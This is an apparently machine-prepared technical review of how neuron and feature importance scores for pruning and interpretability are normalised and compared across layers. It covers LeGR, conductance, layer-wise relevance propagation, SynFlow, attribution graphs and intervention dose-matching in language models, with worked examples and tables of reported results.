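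Reusing one ranking at different sizes assumes that the best small network is contained in the best larger one. If the best large network has 40 units in one layer and 60 in another, and the best small one has 45 and 10, no single ranking can produce both, because pruning further never adds units to a layer. Chin and colleagues tested this assumption by learning rankings at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the operations and using each one at the other sizes. The pruned networks had similar accuracy whichever ranking they used, so the assumption seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, in ResNet-56.

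The method also assumes that the length of the weight vector ranks units correctly within a layer, because a scale and a shift cannot change that order. This assumption is doubtful for ablation, since squared weights predicted exact ablation poorly within the layers of the VGG-16 trained on birds. The same correction can be applied to other scores. *Physics Inspired Criterion for Pruning-Quantization Joint Learning* (Xie, Fan and colleagues, 2023) learns a scale and a shift for the average matrix rank of a unit's feature maps, which is used as a measure of how much information the maps hold.

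On CIFAR-10, LeGR cut ResNet-56 to 47% of its operations while accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.7%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.3% when LeGR kept 47% of its operations. With the 2019 gate score of Molchanov and colleagues, accuracy fell more, from 76.2% to 74.5%, with 55% of operations kept, but such comparisons also reflect differences in retraining. The comparison with AMC is better controlled, because both methods tested the same number of candidates with the same amount of retraining. On CIFAR-100, LeGR was more accurate than AMC, especially for small networks.

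### Damage that retraining can repair

LAMP is designed to limit the change in the trained network's output, while LeGR maximises the accuracy of a smaller network after some retraining. These goals can rank units differently. Suppose removing unit A raises the loss by 0.5, but retraining reduces the rise to 0.01. Removing unit B raises the loss by 0.1, and retraining reduces the rise only to 0.09. A matters more to the network before retraining, but it is the better unit to prune if the network will be retrained. A correction learned from accuracy after retraining will therefore tend to rate a layer low if retraining easily repairs the damage from pruning it.

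Chin and colleagues' own mathematical interpretation supports this objection. They bound the rise in loss after pruning and retraining, and include the cost of computation. The resulting score for a unit is

$$\Omega_l\,\lVert\Theta_i\rVert \;-\; \Omega_l^2\,\eta\,\tau \;-\; \lambda R_l$$

Here $\Omega_l$ limits how fast the loss can change with the weights of layer $l$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tau$ is the number of retraining steps, $R_l$ is the amount of computation the layer requires, and $\lambda$ sets how much that computation counts. (The paper's final formula has a plus sign before the second term, but the preceding step of the derivation gives a minus.) With $\lambda = 0$, a unit with $\Omega_l = 2$ and length 6 scores 12 without retraining, and one with $\Omega_l = 1$ and length 10 scores 10. If $\eta\tau = 2$, the scores become 4 and 8, which reverses the order even though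 the original network is the same. The bound assumes that retraining does as much harm as possible, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. But it shows that the shift can depend on the training schedule and the weight given to computation.

Qian, Qi and Chen (2026), in *Relative Kinetic Utility*, report a reversal of this kind in practice. They removed 30% of the MLP neurons from Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model, and tested it on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 27.0% after pruning by a first-order Taylor score and 9.7% after pruning by Wanda-Struct, which uses weights and activations. After 150 steps of light retraining, accuracy rose to 35.6% with the Taylor score and 39.0% with Wanda-Struct. The two methods remove different units within layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the factor between layers, but it shows that the damage before retraining can be a poor guide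 to what remains afterwards.

Someone pruning a network can accept the objection and still prefer LeGR. Nobody uses the pruned network before retraining, so damage that retraining repairs doesn't matter. LeGR's search also tests the removal of many units together, whereas exact ablation removes one at a time. Accuracy after retraining is the right quantity to optimise for pruning, but optimising it doesn't make the learned scores a measure of importance in the original network.

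To get closer to such a measure, one could run the search without retraining, as Chin and colleagues did in one test, and set the target size by the number of units instead of operations. The correction would then reflect the immediate damage from removing many units. In their tests, the amount of retraining during the search mattered most when they pruned the network heavily.

*Gate Decorator* (You, Yan and colleagues, 2019) rejects corrections between layers for scores that estimate the change in loss, arguing that these scores are already comparable and that normalising them adds error. Its own score uses a gate, like the 2019 score of Molchanov and colleagues. It attributes the older Taylor criterion's need for normalisation to differences in feature map size, although it describes that score as a sum over positions when the formula takes an average. For measuring importance in the existing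 network, an uncorrected estimate of the change in loss is a better starting point than weight size with a learned correction, provided that the estimate is accurate.

### Layer budgets in language models

Many recent methods for language models first decide what share of each layer's weights or neurons to remove, then use a local score to choose which ones. This amounts to setting a separate cutoff for each layer, so it serves the same purpose as LeGR's scale and shift.

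Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, tested the assumption that LAMP makes about relative errors. They added random noise to one layer's output in LLaMA-2-7B, with a norm of 1% of the output's norm, and measured the relative error at the last layer. Its ratio to the original relative error is

$$r_l = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{relative error at the last layer}}{\text{relative error at layer } l}\right]$$

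The factor $r_l$ varied across layers, so equal relative errors in different layers did different amounts of damage. Later layers usually amplified errors from early layers and reduced errors from middle and late ones. $r_l$ could also differ substantially between neighboring layers, so depth alone doesn't determine it.

Jing and colleagues used $\log r_l$ to adjust existing budgets, removing less from layers with a high ratio and more from those with a low one. They kept the total fixed and pruned 70% of the weights without retraining. One set of starting budgets came from OWL, which protects layers with many unusually large activations. For LLaMA-2-7B the perplexities were:

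| Budgets | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 5.12 |
| Same share from every layer | 72.90 |
| OWL | 30.55 |
| OWL with a random adjustment | 36.72 |
| OWL with the measured adjustment | 23.19 |
| A steadily rising share from first layer to last | 22.00 |

The random adjustment made the model worse, so the measured ratios are informative about the layers. The adjustment based on those ratios lowered perplexity in 25 of 28 cases across seven models, two pruning methods and two sets of starting budgets. However, Jing and colleagues tuned its strength on the same dataset they used for testing, and the simple rising budget in the last row did slightly better than the adjustment on this model.

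The ratios also depended on the size of the noise. With noise a hundredth as large, relative errors grew with depth whichever layer they started in. A gradient describes the effect of arbitrarily small changes, so it can miss the compensation that occurs when pruning makes large ones. This may explain a result in *PALS* (2026), where LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 47 with budgets based on gradients, 24 with random budgets and 11 with budgets based on activations. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) still sets its budgets from gradient norms, which fall with depth, so it prunes late layers more. This matches the rising budget in the table, so gradients may give a useful trend in some settings even if their sizes are misleading.

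Varying the budget by layer can help when removing neurons as well as weights. *LILA* (2026) reports that varying the share of neurons removed from each layer of LLaMA-2-7B, with 25% removed overall, lowered perplexity from 10.92 to 10.23 and raised average accuracy from 57.8% to 61.4%. Its comparison at 30% is less fair because it required every layer to keep at least 65% of its neurons. As a result, the varied budgets removed only 26.6% overall, while the uniform ones removed the full 30%.

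Varying the pruning budget between layers may help less in newer models. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found similar results for uniform and varied budgets in Qwen3-8B after removing 20% of the weights. *PALS* also found little benefit in newer models and suggests that their layers are more equally important. But light pruning could hide differences that appear when more weights are removed. When Jing and colleagues removed 70% of Qwen3-8B's weights, OWL lowered perplexity from 82.5 to 66.4.

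Even a good budget doesn't identify the important units. Qian and colleagues ran FANG, another pruning method, with different sample texts. The number of neurons kept in each layer didn't change between runs, but for any two runs, only 67% to 70% of the neurons kept in either were kept in both. A learned budget can therefore set the right amount to remove from layers 2 and 20 without showing whether a particular neuron in layer 2 matters more than one in layer 20.

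## Scores with a fixed total in every layer

Some researchers compute scores first and then correct them, either by dividing them by a layer's norm or by learning a scale for each layer. An alternative is to distribute one quantity, such as the network's output, among the units of each layer. If the output is 10, the scores in layer 2 sum to 10, and so do those in layer 20. A unit with a score of 1 then accounts for a tenth of the output, whichever layer it is in.

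### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, built such a score from integrated gradients, a method for dividing a prediction among the inputs. Let $F$ be the network's output, $x$ the input and $x'$ a baseline that carries no information, such as a black image. Integrated gradients moves from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line and, for each input, adds up the gradient times the step along the way. Conductance counts the part of this sum that passes through a hidden unit $y$:

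$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The derivatives are those at the point $x' + \alpha(x-x')$. Suppose the input can reach the output only through a layer with units $y_1, \dots, y_n$. By the chain rule, $\sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$, so the layer's conductances sum to

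$$\int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(x')$$

The total is the same for every such layer.

Following a path also helps when the output saturates. Let $y = 2x$ and $F = \min(y, 1)$, and let $x$ go from 0 to 1. The gradient is zero at the end of the path, so gradient times activation gives $y$ a score of 0. The conductance of $y$ is 1, because the integral includes the first half of the path, where the output rises.

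Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the gradient along the same path but leaves out how much the unit changes:

$$\mathrm{IntInf}^{y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,d\alpha$$

Internal influence scores have no fixed total, and they can have the wrong sign. Suppose a hidden unit computes $y = -x$ and the network's output is $F = y$. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1. The unit's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1. Internal influence also fails the rescaling test for ReLU units, which conductance passes.

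Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs is unnecessary, because $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ is just the rate at which $y$ changes along the path. With points $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$ on the line from $x'$ to $x$, conductance is approximately

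$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\left[\,y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\,\right]$$

Each step takes one backward pass, which covers every unit.

### Conductance against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested four scores on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using 5,484 feature maps from nine layers. For each of 100 images and each score, they took the ten highest-scoring maps, ablated them one at a time and recorded the fall in the predicted class's logit. The table gives Pearson's correlation between the scores and these falls.

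| Score | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

The score that best predicts the effect of ablation has no fixed total. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount its result because ablating one map at a time resembles taking a gradient, so the test favours gradient-based scores. Their objection is reasonable if the goal is to divide up the output, but the best predictor is more useful for learning what happens when a unit is missing. The four correlations also cover partly different maps, since each score selected its own top ten.

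In a second test, they ablated maps together, starting with the highest conductance, until the predicted class changed. This took 3.7 maps on average and never more than 16. Ablating the ten maps with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images. They did not run this test for gradient times activation.

Shrikumar and colleagues checked whether the conductances of some of a layer's units sum to those units' combined effect on the output. In a digit classifier, they took the 10% of a layer's units that differed most from their baseline activations, set them all to those baselines, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores.

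| Score | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

Conductance and DeepLIFT both have fixed totals, but conductance was no more accurate than the simple gradient estimate. DeepLIFT did better because it uses a special rule for fully connected layers. Without that rule, its errors were about the same as the others'. A fixed total guarantees that a layer's scores add up to the effect of setting all its units to their baselines, but it guarantees nothing about the effect of setting only one unit, or a tenth of them.

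### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output without following a path. It starts at the output and passes a quantity called relevance down through the network, layer by layer. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits: all the relevance that flows into a unit flows out again to the units below. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, use a version that counts only positive contributions:

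$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $(\cdot)^+$ turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose units A and B, with activations 2 and 1, feed units C and D, which have relevances of 6 and 4. The weights from A and B are 1 and 1 to C, and −1 and 3 to D.

| Unit | Contribution to C | Contribution to D | Share of C's 6 | Share of D's 4 | Relevance |
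|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The scores add up to 10 in both layers. The rule doesn't account for A's inhibition of D, so A's score doesn't reflect that ablating A would raise D's activation from 1 to 3.

Another version of the rule uses the signed contributions. D's total input is 1, so A's share of D's relevance is −2 times 4, or −8, and B's is 12. A ends up with −4 and B with 14, which still sum to 10.

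Samek and colleagues point out that biases can break the conservation. If C also had a bias of 3 and the rule counted it as a contribution, half of C's relevance would go to the bias instead of to A and B.

LRP passes the rescaling test for ReLU units because it uses only the products $a_i w_{ij}$. But two networks that compute the same function can still have different relevance scores. For example, Yeom and colleagues had to merge each batch normalisation step into the preceding convolution before applying LRP to ResNets. Merging these steps changes the scores but not the predictions.

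### Pruning by relevance

Yeom and colleagues score feature maps for pruning by starting with a relevance of 1 at the correct class for each image and adding up each map's relevance over all its positions. They argue that because the total is fixed, these scores don't need to be rescaled by layer, whereas scores from the 2016 Taylor criterion do.

The positive version of LRP already rescales the scores in each layer. No unit has a negative score and every layer's scores sum to 1, so dividing them by the layer's ℓ1 norm would change nothing.

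Yeom and colleagues compared relevance with the ℓ2-normalised Taylor criterion, removing 5% of the feature maps at a time and retraining after each step.

| Network and images | Maps removed | Unpruned | Taylor, ℓ2 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 55% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| VGG-16, flowers | 70% | 82.3% | 72.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
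| ResNet-50, scenes | 55% | 88.3% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50, sporting events | 55% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 94.2% |

The advantage was larger without retraining. In one experiment, they pruned ImageNet classifiers for three classes, using ten images per class to compute the scores. At the pruning level with the largest gap, relevance was ahead by 9.6 percentage points in VGG-16, 61.8 in ResNet-18 and 51.8 in ResNet-50.

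Relevance also depended less than the Taylor criterion on the choice of sample data. In small networks trained on artificial data, Yeom and colleagues computed each score from different samples of ten points per class and compared the 250 highest-ranked neurons out of 3,000. The top 250 from two samples had about 93% of their neurons in common when ranked by relevance, but about 48% when ranked by the Taylor criterion.

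The pruning results don't show how much of relevance's advantage comes from the fixed total, because relevance and the Taylor criterion also treat width differently. Like ℓ1 normalisation, a fixed total lowers the average score in wide layers more than ℓ2 normalisation does. Relevance should therefore prune the wide, late layers of VGG-16 more heavily. Yeom and colleagues observed this, and found that the Taylor criterion pruned more evenly across layers. Testing the Taylor criterion with ℓ1 instead of ℓ2 normalisation would help to separate the effect of score quality from the effect of width. Yeom and colleagues measured accuracy after pruning, so their experiments don't show how well relevance predicts the exact ablation ranking.

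### Whether equal totals make units comparable

The argument for comparing these scores across layers has three steps:

1. The scores in every layer sum to the same total.
2. A unit's score is therefore its share of that total.
3. Units with equal shares are equally important, even if they are in different layers.

The third step fails when importance means the effect of ablation. Suppose a layer has two units, $y_1$ and $y_2$, which both rise from 0 to 1 as the input goes from the baseline to its actual value. The table shows three ways the rest of the network might turn them into an output that also rises from 0 to 1.

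| Output | Conductance of each unit | Fall in the output when one unit returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $(y_1 + y_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\min(y_1 + y_2,\, 1)$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\max(0,\, y_1 + y_2 - 1)$ | 0.5 | 1 |

The conductances always sum to 1, but the ablation effects can sum to 0, 1 or 2. They sum to 0 when either unit alone is enough, and to 2 when both are necessary. If one layer of a network is redundant and another is not, their units can have the same conductances even though their ablation effects are very different.

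In a plain chain of layers, setting all the units of any layer to their baselines removes the whole difference between $F(x)$ and $F(x')$. Equal totals are therefore correct as a measure of the effect of removing a whole layer. Because that effect is the same for every layer in the chain, the totals can't show that one layer matters more than another.

The average score also falls with width, which is right only if a wider layer divides the same work among more units.

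The second step is a problem for signed scores. Suppose one layer has scores of 0.6 and 0.4 and another has 5 and −4. Both sum to 1, but calling 5 a share of 1 makes little sense. Ranking by absolute score puts both units of the second layer above those of the first. That may be right, since units that oppose each other can each have a large effect. But the absolute scores sum to 1 in one layer and 9 in the other, so the fixed total no longer constrains the ranking.

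Skip connections undermine the first step, because part of the output bypasses the units of a layer. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide the relevance $R_i$ at the point where a block's output $h_m$ joins the skip connection's output $h_s$. The block receives

$$(R_m)_i = \frac{|(h_m)_i|}{|(h_m)_i| + |(h_s)_i|}\,R_i$$

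and the skip connection gets the rest. If the block adds 1 to a value of 9, it gets a tenth of the relevance. They also tried giving half to each path, which would assign the same total to every block regardless of what it computes. Both rules conserve relevance, so conservation alone doesn't determine how much a block should get. Otsuki and colleagues chose the proportional rule after tests of how well the resulting heatmaps identified important pixels, which is a different question from how much the blocks' units matter.

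Conductance doesn't require this choice, and in a residual network the units' total conductance can differ between layers. Suppose the stream starts at 1. Unit $y$ in the first layer adds 1, and unit $z$ in the second adds twice the current stream, or 4, so the output is 6. With a baseline of 0, the conductance of $y$ is 3, because $z$ triples $y$'s contribution, and the conductance of $z$ is 4. The rest of the output, 3 in the first layer and 2 in the second, bypasses these units. In this linear example, 3 and 4 are also the exact effects of ablating $y$ and $z$. The lack of a fixed total for the units' scores can therefore be an advantage when comparing layers.

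### SynFlow and layer collapse

A fixed total can even cause a pruning method to destroy a network. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, studied scores for single weights of the form

$$S(\theta) = \theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is any number computed from the network's output, such as the loss. They proved that in a ReLU network, the scores of the weights and bias going into a hidden unit have the same sum as the scores of the weights coming out of it.

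The rescaling test multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divides its outgoing weights by $c$. This leaves $\mathcal{R}$ unchanged, so the derivative of $\mathcal{R}$ with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c = 1$, this derivative is the sum of the unit's incoming scores minus the sum of its outgoing scores, so the two sums are equal. In a fully connected network without biases, every layer therefore has the same total score, and a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its number of weights.

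Suppose a layer of 100 weights and a layer of 10,000 each have a total score of 1, so their average scores are 0.01 and 0.0001. If the scores within each layer are similar, removing the 10,000 lowest-scoring weights at once deletes the entire larger layer, which is called layer collapse. In an untrained VGG-19, two methods with closely related scores, SNIP and GraSP, pruned the largest layers most heavily, as this reasoning predicts. Random pruning emptied the smallest layer first, and pruning by weight size emptied the widest layers.

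Removing the weights in stages and recomputing the scores each time solves the problem. When half of a layer's weights are gone, the scores of the remaining ones still add up to the same total, so their average doubles. Tanaka and colleagues proved that a method never empties a layer unnecessarily if its scores are positive and have a fixed total in every layer, and if the scores removed in each round add up to less than one layer's total whenever possible. The proof doesn't cover scores with mixed signs.

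SynFlow makes all scores positive by replacing every weight with its absolute value. It feeds in an input of all ones and uses the sum of the outputs as $\mathcal{R}$. A weight's score is then the combined strength of all paths from input to output that pass through it. SynFlow prunes in 100 rounds before training and uses no data. In 12 combinations of networks and image datasets, it gave the best accuracy when less than about 3% of the weights remained. With more weights left, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better.

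Giving every layer the same total score protects layers much as LAMP does, but the scores still don't measure importance. A weight's score can double because other weights in its layer have been removed, even if its role in the network hasn't changed. SynFlow's scores also can't reflect what a unit does for a particular task, because they don't depend on the data.

Training also pushes ordinary weight sizes toward a fixed total. With very small training steps, the rate of change of $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ is $-\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, which is a score of the same form. The sum of squared weights therefore changes at the same rate in every layer of a simple fully connected network. Tanaka and colleagues found that after training a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the average squared weight in a layer was roughly inversely proportional to the layer's size. This conservation law may therefore cause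 part of the difference between layers in a ranking by weight size.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that a score propagated backward through a language model could identify influential attention heads even though its total is not exactly the same in every layer. The method, LTP, starts with the vector used to read the chosen token's logit from the residual stream and carries it back through the network. At each layer, it replaces the attention and MLP computations with linear approximations and adds their contributions to the vector. The score of a head or neuron is the dot product of its output with the vector that reaches it. This score includes effects through later layers, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to score the whole network.

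The researchers compared LTP with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 prompts in which the model has to name the right person.

| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation, all 1,024 heads | 0.39 |
| Spearman's correlation, heads with a substantial effect | 0.905 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.80 |
| Heads in both top-20 lists | 70% |

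Jantsch and colleagues attribute the 0.39 to about 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order can change with tiny errors. This is plausible, because Spearman's correlation weights the order of these heads as heavily as that of the others. The 0.905 is more relevant for finding the heads behind a behaviour, but the researchers needed the patching results to choose the heads it covers. Also, six of LTP's top 20 heads were not in the true top 20. The comparison doesn't separate pairs of heads within a layer from pairs in different layers, so the errors between layers could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

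LTP fails to conserve its total only because its linear approximation of the attention softmax leaves a constant term that absorbs some of the score. Jantsch and colleagues measured a loss of about 2.3% per layer, with more in late layers than in early ones. At the input, the gap between the scores and the target logit was 0.73 on their normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. Over the model's 32 layers, losses of 2.3% add up to 74%, which seems to agree with the gap of 0.73. If so, only about a quarter of the logit reaches the input, and totals in the first layers are well below those in the last.

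### Influence in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., Anthropic, 2025) introduced a different kind of normalisation with its attribution graphs. The researchers replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a component trained to imitate them, whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. An attribution graph shows how strongly these features affect each other and the output on one prompt. The method holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, so the effects between features are linear.

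To find the features that matter most, researchers normalise the edges coming into each node instead of the scores in each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the approach to diffusion models, gives the formula. If $A_{i\to j}$ is the direct effect of node $i$ on node $j$, then

$$\hat A_{ij} = \frac{|A_{i\to j}|}{\sum_{i'} |A_{i'\to j}|}, \qquad B = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence on the target is its entry in $B$, the sum of the strengths of all paths between the node and the target. A path's strength is the product of its normalised edges.

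Suppose the target receives edges of 3 from C, −1 from D and 4 directly from A, which is in an earlier layer. The normalised edges are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. If C receives equal edges from A and B, and D receives an edge only from B, the influences are 0.69 for A, 0.31 for B, 0.375 for C and 0.125 for D. The influences of A and B sum to 1, but those of C and D sum to only 0.5, because the direct edge from A bypasses them. Layers can therefore have different totals under this normalisation when there are skip connections.

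However, this normalization discards the absolute sizes of the edges. If a node receives edges of 2 and 2, each gets a share of 0.5. If it receives 202 and −198, the sum is still 4 and the shares are still about 0.5, but removing the source of the first edge changes the node by 202 instead of 2. A feature's influence can poorly predict the effect of ablating it when the inputs to later features largely cancel.

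Researchers mostly use influence to shrink a graph to a readable size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) selects features with a default cutoff of 95%. These cutoffs apply to nodes from all layers at once, so they rely on influence being comparable across layers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which builds graphs of the hidden states at each token, avoids that assumption by pruning the edges between each pair of layers separately.

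## Matching the size of interventions and dividing by a reference effect

A common scale has three conditions, one of which is that the interventions are comparable in size. A researcher can meet this condition by fixing the size of each change before the experiment. Rescaling the scores afterwards can't show how much of the difference between two layers comes from the sizes of the interventions. Alternatively, the researcher can let the sizes differ and divide each effect by a reference effect, such as the whole difference between two runs. The first method requires choosing a measure of size and the second a reference effect, and different choices can rank the same layers differently.

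### Four ways to match the dose

Changing a transformer neuron's activation by $\Delta h$ moves the residual stream by $\Delta h$ times the neuron's output vector $w$. The length of this move, $|\Delta h|\,\lVert w\rVert$, measures the size of the intervention better than $\Delta h$ alone, because it stays the same when the activation is multiplied by a positive constant and $w$ is divided by that constant.

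A researcher can match interventions by absolute norm, moving the residual stream by the same length in every layer, or by relative norm, moving it by the same fraction of its own length at each layer. A researcher can also change each unit by one standard deviation of its activation over a data set. Another option is to leave the sizes of the interventions as they are and compare each effect with the effects of random changes of equal norm in the same layer.

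Suppose the loss rises by 0.05 for each unit of length that the stream moves along the output vector of unit A in layer 2, and by 0.02 for each unit of length along that of unit B in layer 20. The stream's norm is 10 at layer 2 and 100 at layer 20. A's contribution to the stream has a standard deviation of 0.4, and B's has a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Dose | Change for A | Change for B | Rise in loss, A | Rise in loss, B |
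|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute norm of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10% of the stream's norm | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| One standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

A ranks above B when interventions are matched by absolute norm, but the order reverses when they are matched by relative norm, because a tenth of the residual stream's norm is ten times as large at layer 20.

Relative matching is hard to defend for comparing single units. It changes B by 12.5 standard deviations and A by only 2.5, and it removes the real disadvantage B has from writing into a longer stream. Relative matching makes more sense for comparing models. If one model's embedding and writes are twice as long as another's, a fixed absolute dose has about half the effect in the first model, while a fixed relative dose has the same effect in both.

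In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used relative norm to measure changes caused by the prompt itself. They gave five language models conversations with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age, and asked for film recommendations. At the last token, they measured how far the hints moved the residual stream and divided by the stream's norm when the model was given only the final question. For each conversation, they averaged this ratio over ten layers. In the strongest case, the average correlated at 0.87 with how much the recommendations changed. The divisor is the same for every conversation, so it can't affect a correlation computed at one layer. It only affects how much each layer counts in the average.

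### Sensitivity and importance in use

A unit's sensitivity is the effect of changing it divided by the size of the change. Its importance in use is the effect of the variation that occurs on real inputs. For small changes, importance in use is roughly the sensitivity times the typical size of the variation. In the example, A is 2.5 times as sensitive as B but only 1.25 times as important in use. If A's standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.4, B would be more important in use, although A's sensitivity would be the same.

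The gradient measures how sensitive the network's output is to a unit's activation. Ablation to the mean and ablation by resampling come closer to measuring the unit's importance in use, because the size of the change they make depends on how much the unit varies. If the activation is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, ablation to the mean changes it by $0.8\sigma$ on average and resampling changes it by $1.13\sigma$. Ablation to zero also removes the unit's average activation, so it can make a large change to a unit that hardly varies.

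The appropriate measure depends on the purpose. Storing activations with fewer digits adds a small rounding error to all of them, so someone who does this needs to know the sensitivities. Someone who wants to know which units the network relies on for ordinary inputs needs to measure importance in use.

The standard deviation is a poor intervention size for units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero otherwise, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each increase of 1 in activation. The standard deviation is 0.1, so changing the activation by one standard deviation changes the loss by 0.03, but the activation never changes by 0.1 on real text. Ablating the unit to zero raises the loss by 3 on the one token where it is active and by 0.0003 on average over all tokens. For such a unit, the effect on the tokens where it is active is more informative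 than the effect of a one-standard-deviation change or the average effect of ablation.

### Equal corrections at six layers

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, matched the absolute norms of interventions at six layers of Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer language model. They used 72 cases in which the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly but got a reworded version wrong. In the run on the reworded question, they moved the residual stream at the last token toward its value in the run on the original. The direction of this step differed between layers, but within each case its length was the same at all six, to within about 0.15%. The length was half the distance between the two runs at layer 40, where the distance was smallest in every case.

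The table shows how much the step raised the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

| Layer | 40 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain in margin | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.155 | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.417 |

The largest rise between neighboring tested layers was 0.196, from layer 52 to layer 54 (95% interval 0.143 to 0.258). The value at layer 54 was 0.049 higher than at layer 56 (interval 0.007 to 0.096).

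Matching the step sizes reduced the measured advantage of layer 54 over layer 40 by a factor of four to five. In another test with the 72 cases, moving the stream halfway to its original value raised the margin by 2.153 at layer 54 and by 0.023 at layer 40, where the matched step was also a halfway step. Comparing halfway steps would therefore make a correction at layer 54 look about 94 times as effective as one at layer 40. With steps of equal norm, the ratio is about 20. The ratios differ because the halfway step is larger at layer 54, where the two runs are further apart.

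The experiment shows that larger steps don't fully explain the advantage of late layers. It also counts against a general rule that, among the tested layers, corrections work better closer to the output, since layer 56 did slightly worse than layer 54.

The test does not establish that layer 54 would also come first with relative doses. If effects are proportional to dose and the stream is more than about 12% longer at layer 56 than at layer 54, relative matching puts layer 56 first. The small gain at layer 40 is also ambiguous. Hu and colleagues corrected only the last token, so later attention layers could still bring in information from the rest of the reworded question and undo the correction. The test also does not compare the units of the six layers. The stream at layer 54 contains everything that earlier layers have written to it, so correcting it partly corrects their output.

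In the same study, Hu and colleagues measured how the effect depends on the size of the intervention by moving the stream at layer 54 different fractions of the way to its original value in 187 failed cases.

| Share of the distance | Mean gain in margin | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11 | 17.6% |
| 50% | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 75% | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 100% | 4.79 | 80.7% |

The gain in margin is nearly proportional to the dose, so doubling the dose in one layer would roughly double that layer's score. The share of corrected answers, however, almost triples when the dose rises from 25% to 50% but grows by only a sixth from 75% to 100%. If the metric is the number of answers changed, the ratio between two layers' scores therefore depends on the dose, even if both layers get the same one. The matched steps at the six layers were so small that the differences in corrected answers weren't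 significant.

### Equal norms with unequal effects

Two changes of equal norm in the same layer can have very different effects. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, changed the hidden states of Pythia-410M at every token in layers 8 to 15. They either changed each vector's length without turning it or turned it in a random direction without changing its length.

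| Norm of the change | Rise in loss from changing the length | Rise in loss from turning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

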